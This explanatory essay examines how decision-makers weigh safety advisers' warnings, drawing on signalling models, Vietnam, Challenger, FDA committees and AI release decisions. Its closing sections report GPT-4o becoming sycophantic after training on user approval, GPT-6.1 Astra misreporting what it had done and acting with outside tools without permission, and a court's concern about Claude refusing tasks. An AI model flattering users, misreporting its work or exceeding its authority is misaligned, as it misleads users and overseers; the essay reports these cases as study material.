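If the cautious adviser recommends holding a system, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 20 to only 28 per cent, because that adviser objects to most safe systems too. The same recommendation from the release-minded adviser raises it to 86 per cent. Approval is more informative when it comes from the cautious adviser, lowering the chance to 3 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when the release-minded adviser approves.

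Advice is useful only if it can change the decision. By the rule given earlier, an executive who thinks releasing an unsafe system is twice as bad as holding a safe one should hold when the chance of danger is above 33 per cent. Without advice, this executive releases everything. A warning from the release-minded adviser can change that because it raises the estimated chance of danger to 86 per cent, while the cautious adviser's warning raises it to only 28 per cent. An executive who thinks an unsafe release is nine times as bad should hold when the chance is above 10 per cent, and without advice holds everything. Only the cautious adviser can persuade this executive to release a system, because the estimated chance of danger is still 11 per cent after the release-minded adviser calls it safe.

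Each executive therefore learns only from the adviser who shares their leaning. This selective exposure is a form of the bolstering described earlier, but in Calvert's model it is a sensible use of limited advice. It can still do harm if the executive gives too little weight to the public's losses, because they will then choose advisers who fit the wrong threshold. The adviser whose warnings are persuasive also misses half of the unsafe systems.

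Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. The numbers support only the weaker claim that the biased adviser's unexpected warning is stronger evidence than a neutral adviser's. If a neutral adviser recommended a hold for 80 per cent of unsafe systems and 20 per cent of safe ones, a hold recommendation would raise the estimated chance of danger to 50 per cent. That is lower than the 86 per cent for the biased adviser, but still enough to stop the first executive.

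### Advisers who exaggerate

The advisers in this example report what they think, but others choose their words to influence the decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can still learn from such advisers. In their model, the adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different action, and can say anything without penalty.

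Suppose a model needs between 0 and 100 more days of testing, with every number equally likely. A safety adviser knows the right number. The executive wants to test for exactly that long, but the adviser wants ten days more. If the executive believed any number the adviser gave, the adviser would add ten days to the right number. The executive would learn to subtract ten, the adviser would add more, and soon no exact number would be credible.

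The adviser can still make a rough statement honestly. Suppose "short" means that the model needs less than 30 days of testing and "long" means that it needs more. The executive then orders the middle of the stated range, which is 15 days for "short" and 65 for "long". If the model needs exactly 30 days, the adviser would like 40, which is equally far from both. The adviser therefore prefers the 15-day test if the model needs less than 30 days and the 65-day test if it needs more, and has nothing to gain by lying.

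| Extra days the adviser wants | Ranges the adviser can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 or more | None |

The ranges are widest where the danger is greatest. Even an adviser who wants only two extra days cannot credibly tell the executive whether a model needs 65 days or 95, because the executive expects exaggeration and an adviser who was exaggerating would also use the strongest words.

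Crawford and Sobel showed that a decision-maker can generally expect to do better as the adviser's aims come closer to their own, provided the two settle on the most informative way of communicating. This is consistent with Calvert's result, which he reached by a different argument. Both results concern advice the decision-maker cannot check. A safety adviser who gives the product team a test it can rerun needs much less trust.

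### After a false alarm

Executives usually have to learn from experience how readily an adviser objects. Suppose an executive thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be cautious, as in the first example, or discerning. A discerning adviser catches 95 per cent of unsafe systems, as a cautious one does, but objects to only 10 per cent of safe ones. The new adviser's first objection raises the executive's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 20 to 40 per cent.

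If the system proves safe, the executive should now be 86 per cent sure that the adviser is the cautious kind, because a cautious adviser is six times as likely to raise a false alarm. The adviser's next warning then raises the chance of danger only to 31 per cent. An executive who holds when that chance is above 33 per cent would follow the first warning and ignore the second, even if the evidence behind the second was just as good. After a second false alarm, another warning would raise the chance only to 29 per cent, so most of the loss of credibility comes from the first.

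Something similar may happen with real warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

Unlike tornado forecasters, advisers who warn about an AI system often don't find out whether they were right. If an unsafe system causes visible harm only one time in ten, nine out of ten correct warnings that executives override will look like false alarms. If the company holds the system back, it can't learn whether the warning was correct unless someone keeps testing the system. Before a company trusts an adviser less because nothing happened, it should investigate whether the danger was real.

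### Hawks and doves

Political scientists have studied advisers' leanings most closely in decisions about war, where hawks are more willing than doves to use force. If Calvert's argument describes presidents well, a hawk who advises restraint should influence them more than a dove who gives the same advice.

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, assembled records of 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers during the Cold War. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was. The more hawks dominated a debate, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after controlling for the president's own leaning.

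The study is good evidence that advisers matter even though the president outranks them all. It is weaker evidence that their advice causes the president's decisions, because presidents choose whom to consult, and a president who already wants to fight may invite more hawks. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders design the process to regulate their advisers' influence. The main result also does not show that presidents pay special attention to unexpected advice.

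Robert Schub, one of the four researchers, has described findings that fit Calvert's argument less well. According to FIU's summary of his talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, hawks and hawkish messages win because other people defer to them, especially conservative leaders who admire the traits they associate with hawks. More experience or better social connections did not give advisers more influence. By Calvert's argument, a hawk's recommendation to use force should carry little information because it is expected, yet it prevails.

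Politics may explain part of this, because an adviser's reputation can matter more than the advice when a leader needs to convince other people. In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that presidents worry about elites such as advisers, legislators and generals, as well as about voters. A president with a dovish reputation needs hawks to vouch for a decision and may make concessions to keep their support, while a hawkish president needs doves less. *Learning and Signalling* (1997), a mathematical model that builds on Calvert's, similarly assumes that policymakers consult experts partly to convince others.

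Enlarging the group may not lead to more restraint. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large experiments on mental habits that favour conflict, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did, whether one member was in charge or all had an equal say. Diverse groups were no less biased than uniform ones.

### George Ball and Vietnam

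President Lyndon Johnson considered the advice of George Ball, his under secretary of state, on Vietnam but did not follow it. In October 1964, Ball wrote a 67-page memorandum questioning the assumptions behind American policy there. Johnson read it the following February and discussed it with his advisers. On 1 July 1965, Ball sent him another paper, warning that nobody could promise victory however many troops the United States sent and recommending a compromise settlement.

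Three weeks later Johnson asked Ball to put his case to the other senior advisers. Ball told them that the war would be long and that the United States could not win it. Johnson asked whether other countries would think America a paper tiger if it withdrew. Ball replied that continuing a war it could not win would do more damage, but the secretaries of state and defense and the national security adviser all disagreed. On 28 July Johnson announced that he would increase US forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000, and by the end of 1968 there were more than half a million.

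James Thomson, a former White House and State Department official, argued in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball's colleagues had turned him into the resident devil's advocate. They asked for his objections from time to time, felt that they had heard the other side, and carried on. Ball complained in his memoirs that Johnson had used the label to hide a real disagreement from outsiders. Nemeth's experiments suggest that the label would also have weakened Ball's influence on the people he was advising.

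In March 1968 Johnson consulted the Wise Men, a group of elder statesmen who had backed the war almost unanimously the previous November. Most of them, including the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, now advised him to begin disengaging. Within a week Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and offered talks. Ball, also a member of the group, had been giving similar advice for over three years, but Acheson was a famous hawk, which may have made the advice more persuasive coming from him.

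Calvert's argument predicts this contrast, but the contrast cannot prove the argument right. By then North Vietnam and its allies had launched the Tet offensive, thousands more Americans had died, and Johnson was losing support in his own party, so he might have changed course no matter who advised him.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed a way to give someone like Ball a better chance. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he argued that presidents should hear a structured debate between advisers who really hold different views. He set three conditions:

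- No side has a large advantage in power, competence, information, analytical staff or skill at bargaining.
- The president takes part, to monitor and regulate the debate.
- There is enough time for real argument.

George also wanted a neutral "custodian" to run the process. The custodian would strengthen the weaker side, bring in someone to argue for an unpopular option that had no advocate, and arrange independent checks when everyone relied on the same source.

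Ball's hearing met the second condition but not the first. He worked with a few aides, while the secretary of defense had the Pentagon's staff and figures. There was also little time. Procedures can do little when a decision-maker wants only the appearance of debate, and many historians think that Johnson had largely decided before the July meetings.

I. M. Destler, replying in the same journal, warned that the method has limits and drawbacks. Presidents have little time, and powerful departments will not willingly give up their advantages. He added that a custodian who also has opinions, as most national security advisers do, will find it hard to stay neutral, and that advocates trying to win may exaggerate. Consulting more people can also make an adviser less truthful. In the model in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader may do better to exclude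 a like-minded adviser, because a better-informed but more biased one may be truthful only when the like-minded adviser is absent.

In an AI company, George's first condition would mean giving the people who argue for a hold enough staff and computing power to test their case. His custodian would run the release debate but have no say in its result. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not fit that description because the chair can decide what the group recommends.

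### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, became the dissenting adviser, and the decision-maker was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

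Amodei gave the department reasons specific to the technology. Anthropic did not think Claude could conduct autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would set the limits. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic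 three days to accept.

The court order records only two uses that Anthropic still refused when the talks failed, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has since described a broader refusal. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Michael may have been describing earlier terms, or interpreting the limit on autonomous warfare broadly.

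Anthropic refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In a four-page memo giving the reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operations, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

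Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. Steptoe, a law firm, explains the second ruling in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the two rulings.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
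|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The district judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. She also found no evidence that it had sought any approval role beyond its usage policy. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive. But it thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident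 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The designation upheld in Washington remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November.

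### Did the Pentagon disbelieve the warning?

Hegseth's word "understandable" suggests that he may have accepted Anthropic's technical concern but rejected its terms. Calvert's argument covers only the technical concern. Anthropic had both recommended holding and refused to supply Claude for the two uses. The refusal went further than advice, though it was not a veto over military policy, since the department could buy another model.

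Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of a critical system makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, officers had good reason to object, though the parties could have dealt with this by agreeing on exceptions in advance.

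Anthropic's reputation also affected how officials described its motives. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement associated with concern about AI risk. They saw Anthropic as the cautious adviser, whose objections are predictable. They had some basis for this view, since Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on both uses.

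But Anthropic was also a seller admitting that its product was not good enough, which sellers seldom do, and it did so with an agreement worth up to $200 million at stake. It had also given up most of its restrictions, which a company opposed to all military work would not have done. For these reasons, its warning deserved more weight than an objection from a group that opposes all military AI.

Hegseth's remark about other suppliers has the opposite weakness, because companies competing for military contracts have a strong reason not to raise concerns. In the invented example, approval from an adviser inclined to release still left an 11 per cent chance of danger. Silence from several suppliers may add little reassurance if they all want the same contract.

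Anthropic also had less predictable supporters. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. These supporters did not persuade the appeals panel, but the judges were deciding what the law let Hegseth do and did not have to decide whether Claude was ready for autonomous warfare.

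Anthropic's frankness may even have hurt it. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government) reports that two judges at the May hearing suggested AI's unpredictability helped justify the designation. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI to support the Pentagon. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer to say nothing about what their models cannot do.

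### The predictable objector

The problem with appointing a permanent safety advocate is that executives will expect the advocate to object. If a company relies instead on people committed to the launch, it will hear very few objections. In the first example, the cautious adviser recommended holding 670 of 1,000 systems, and the release-minded adviser recommended holding 116.

The cautious adviser could gain credibility by objecting less often. Suppose this adviser, like the neutral one, recommended a hold for 80 per cent of unsafe systems and 20 per cent of safe ones. A recommendation to hold would then raise the estimated chance that a system is unsafe to 50 per cent instead of 28, and false alarms would fall from 480 to 160. But the adviser would miss 40 unsafe systems instead of 10. The change is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe system is less than about eleven times as bad as raising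 a false alarm.

Listening to both advisers avoids some of this loss. If their errors are independent, their recommendations together separate four levels of risk.

| Cautious adviser | Release-minded adviser | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 2% |
| Hold | Release | 17% |
| Release | Hold | 44% |
| Hold | Hold | 91% |

Shared test reports would bring these levels closer together, but the table still shows why a company should not replace its safety advocate with someone executives find more persuasive. When the release-minded adviser approves, the figure is either 2 or 17 per cent, depending on the advocate's opinion.

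A company could also ask advisers for the probability of serious harm instead of a verdict. A verdict depends partly on how bad the adviser thinks each error would be, and asking for a probability leaves that judgement to the executive. An advocate might inflate the number, as Crawford and Sobel would expect, but the company can compare a year of forecasts with later test results and correct for the exaggeration.

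Before testing begins, the company could also ask the head of product to write down which results would make them recommend a delay. The safety advocate could check that these results are realistically possible. If one of these results appears, the recommendation to delay comes from someone nobody suspects of being too cautious.

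## When warnings changed the decision and when they did not

AI companies rarely publish their advisers' recommendations, so outsiders cannot count how often the companies follow them. Such a count is possible for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its advisory committees consist mostly of outside experts, with some patient and industry representatives. The committees normally meet in public and usually vote, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

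### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Between 2010 and 2021, FDA advisory committees voted against 66 new drugs and supported 149. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that a year after the vote the FDA had still not approved 58 of the 66 (88 per cent). It had approved 127 of the 149 (85 per cent). Over one year, the agency followed advice against approval about as often as advice to approve.

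Many of the holds were temporary. Sixty drugs received a negative vote that no later committee reversed, and by November 2022 the FDA had approved 20 of them. Approval typically took 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, so they were not necessarily all overrides. Six other drugs lost a first vote but won a second, and the FDA approved all six. But the FDA seldom asked a committee to vote again, so most of the advisers who had objected did not get to vote on the new evidence.

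A few committees each advised the FDA to wait for the results of a particular trial. The agency waited before approving pembrolizumab for a form of breast cancer, but it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before their trial results arrived.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015, including votes on medical devices. The FDA disagreed with 22 per cent of them, and was less likely to disagree when the committee was close to unanimous. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than its advisers in 62 of these disagreements and more lenient in 21. The FDA approved a new product against a negative vote in only eight of those 21 cases.

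In another 12, the committee wanted a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal for a product already on sale, and the FDA did not act within a year. In all, the agency went against 13 of 27 votes on safety actions, or 48 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of the other votes. Daval and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with the agency going against only 3 of 26 safety votes, but they looked only at drugs and gave the agency longer to act. If the 48 per cent figure is closer to the truth, an adviser who wants a company to withdraw a model already in use may have a harder task than one who objects before release.

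More recent counts gave similar results until 2025. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the FDA followed 85 per cent of 88 recommendations within 12 months (*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). A study described in Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* found only six approvals against a negative vote in six years. In 2025, the agency went against three of seven committee votes, twice by approving a drug the committee had opposed, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. From 2020 to 2024, it had gone against 16 per cent of votes. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, because if the FDA still disagreed 16 per cent of the time, it would go against at least three of seven by chance about once in 11 years.

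The fall in advisory meetings is better evidence of change. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counts 14 meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. Companies complained to her that the agency had told them to prepare for a committee meeting and then cancelled it. Officials also told her that the White House now has to approve new committee members. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that the FDA's commissioner had partly replaced the committees with panels of scientists he picked, who shared his views.

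The decline in committee reviews began much earlier. Committees had reviewed 55 per cent of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent of those it approved in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021*. The agreement rate covers only the decisions that the agency chose to put to a vote. If the FDA stopped asking committees about its most doubtful drugs, it could follow every vote and still approve more bad drugs than before.

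In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy. The next day it voted 10 to 3 for a melanoma treatment, although the agency's reviewers considered the treatment's main trial uninterpretable. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* reports that the FDA missed its deadline for deciding on the melanoma treatment.

### Agreement and influence

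A high rate of agreement does not prove that the votes changed any decisions. Daval and colleagues offer three possible explanations for it: the advisers persuade the agency, they predict what it would have done anyway, or the agency arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants. If FDA staff would have turned down 50 of the 58 drugs without consulting anyone, the committees would have changed eight decisions, even though the agency agreed with 88 per cent of their negative votes.

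*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of earlier research, cynically interprets the pattern as the FDA using committees to gain public legitimacy and avoiding them before a controversial reversal. The counts fit that motive but cannot establish it, since the FDA may also skip a second meeting because the new evidence is clear.

The FDA lost some legitimacy after its best-known override of an advisory committee. In June 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after 10 of 11 committee members had voted against it. Several members resigned. Because the vote was public, anyone could see what advice the agency had rejected.

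The FDA also has different incentives from a company judging its own product. Drug makers pay it review fees, but it earns nothing from sales. If it waits, the manufacturer loses money and patients wait for treatment. If it approves a dangerous drug, it takes much of the blame, which may be why it was usually the stricter party in the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied. Competing manufacturers need the same approval, so a careful decision does not let a rival take the market with an untested drug. An AI company that holds back a model loses the sales itself, and its rivals can release theirs the same week. It would be a mistake to expect such a company to follow 88 per cent of its advisers' objections.

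### The night before Challenger

The engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger worked under pressures closer to those in an AI company. Their employer, Morton Thiokol, made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and NASA was a major customer with a crowded launch schedule. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's sections. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the engineers feared that the rings would seal too slowly to stop hot gas from escaping.

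On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol recommended by telephone that NASA not launch unless the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest launch so far. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers described what followed in its report that June. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

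Hardy's answer gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers asked to talk privately and did so for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launching, and none of the engineers had a vote. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

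Boisjoly told the commission that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. At an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. The reversal mattered because the engineers had some evidence that the launch was unsafe but no proof. A safety case would have put the burden of proof back on the people who wanted to launch.

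Their evidence was also stronger than they made it look. They discussed only the flights on which rings had suffered heat damage. One of these was at 75°F, so the damage seemed to have little to do with temperature. The commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results. Still, anyone on the call could have made the same comparison from existing records. A tester who has seen an AI model misbehave in certain conditions should likewise show how often it behaved well in other conditions.

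NASA's top launch officials never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The commission blamed a flawed decision process and found that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

After years of archival research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had followed their rules and believed the joint was safe because they had learned to accept damage to it. In 1981, engineers found erosion on a ring after the shuttle's second flight. They investigated, concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety and approved the next flight. Each time worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*.

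Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had criticized one of these margins. Gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius, and because a test ring failed only when cut three times as deep, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Vaughan's account is more worrying than the commission's for anyone designing an adviser's role, because replacing reckless managers would not have solved the problem. Engineers at Thiokol had also approved many of the earlier flights.

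### Google's chatbot and two versions of GPT-4o

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the release of Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, then removed the recommendation against release from their document and played down the risks, according to sources cited by Nico Grant and Karen Weise in the New York Times the following month.

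Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks and harms. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. Both accounts could be accurate, since a document can list more risks and no longer recommend a hold. On her account, though, the reviewers had no proper way to recommend one. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the objection may have changed how the company released the chatbot, though it did not prevent the release.

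The dispute at OpenAI in May 2024 was about how much time the company allowed for safety tests before releasing GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Members of its safety team told the Washington Post that they had felt pressed to rush the tests for catastrophic risks and that OpenAI had squeezed this testing into a single week, according to Futurism's summary. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

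OpenAI's spokesperson denied that it had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that practice runs beforehand had left enough time to finish them, but that the team had agreed not to do it that way again. Nobody in this account describes a test that GPT-4o failed, and OpenAI's report on the model, published that August, rated its overall risk "medium", which was low enough for release under the company's rules at the time. The launch therefore does not show how OpenAI would have responded to a bad result. The staff's complaint was still reasonable, because a company that has fixed its launch date before testing will find it hard to act on one.

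In April 2025 OpenAI overrode a warning about a later version of the same model, and later admitted that this was a mistake. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes the episode in unusual detail. OpenAI had changed how it trained GPT-4o, partly by rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The new version did well in the standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it while others kept the old version. But some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

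OpenAI had no test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the testers had only their impressions as evidence, while the metrics looked good. The company released the update on 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised bad ideas and encouraged harmful impulses, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the old version.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. People often like flattery, so a test of what users liked could not be expected to catch it, especially after training had rewarded the same reaction. The testers' unease was the only independent check, and OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to the testers more closely. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

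### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back a model for reasons on that list. On 28 September 2026, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, as it had planned. thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to the report, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She also said it was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

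GPT-6.1 had improved in another way, becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports Jain's explanation that there is a trade-off between this persistence and keeping a model within its authority. Some customers would probably have preferred the new model, and a company that measured only completed tasks might have released it, much as OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

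OpenAI kept much of its investment in GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling the release. It planned to find the cause of the two problems and train the same base model further, with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Its existing flagship was less than a month old. On 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The cancelled release had been planned for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on the exact date planned.

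It is less clear that anyone had to dissent. Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If the executives agreed as soon as they saw the test results, nobody opposed the researchers' warning. That is a good outcome, but it does not show how executives would respond to a warning about a model they badly wanted to release.

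### The cases compared

The table adds Axon's drone and ChatGPT's "adult mode" to these five decisions.

| Decision | Who warned | Evidence | How early | Power | Cost of delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | Damage on earlier flights, with the undamaged flights left out | A memo six months before; a formal objection the night before | Advice to managers, who could in effect stop the launch | A short wait for warmer weather, but the proposed limit threatened other winter launches | NASA launched and seven people died |
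| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two product reviewers | Inaccurate and dangerous answers | The month of release | Advice that their director could edit | More time behind ChatGPT | Google released it as a limited experiment |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff | Too little time for tests; no reported failure | About the last week | Advice | A missed launch date | OpenAI released it on time |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers | An impression that something was off | Shortly before release | Advice | Little, since the old version worked | OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later |
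| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers and safety staff | Worse test results than the previous model | Before the planned October release | Advice; leadership decides | A few weeks, with a recent model on sale | OpenAI held it back and released a successor in November |
| Axon's drone, 2022 | Most of an outside ethics board | Judgement after a year of study | Before a small trial; no say on the later plan for schools | Advice and the right to publish | Slower work on an unfinished product | Axon announced a larger plan, then paused it when members resigned |
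| Adult mode, 2026 | An outside council and some staff | Age checks that reportedly misjudged 12% of minors | Up to three months before the planned launch | Advice | A broken public promise and little revenue | OpenAI kept its plan, then put it on hold about two months later |

GPT-6.1 was the only case in which the company's first known response matched the warning. The cases of OpenAI's adult mode and Axon ended in a hold after other pressures had built up, and in the remaining four the companies went ahead.

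### Which conditions fit

A threshold set in advance has helped at OpenAI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company slowed the model's release to add safety tests after judging that its hacking ability might be "Critical", a level OpenAI had defined beforehand. OpenAI's safety overview for the model also describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a similar standard, but did not say what score it required.

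At NASA, Mulloy complained that the eve of a launch was a terrible time to invent new launch criteria. He could not have made that complaint about a temperature limit agreed the previous summer. But agreeing a threshold in advance is not enough if the wrong person can waive it. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of the O-rings, and Mulloy himself waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. A threshold can also weaken an adviser's case, as in May 2024, when GPT-4o's rating permitted a release that some of the testers thought rushed.

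In the four AI releases, warnings changed the decision when measurable evidence supported them. Researchers had test results against GPT-6.1, whereas in April 2025 the results were good and only the testers' impressions counted against release. In other cases, having measurements was not enough. OpenAI had measured the error rate of its age checks and still planned to launch adult mode in January. Thiokol's engineers had the right figures in their files but did not put them together. Numbers seem to help most when they compare the product with something familiar, as the GPT-6.1 results did by showing that it was worse than its predecessor.

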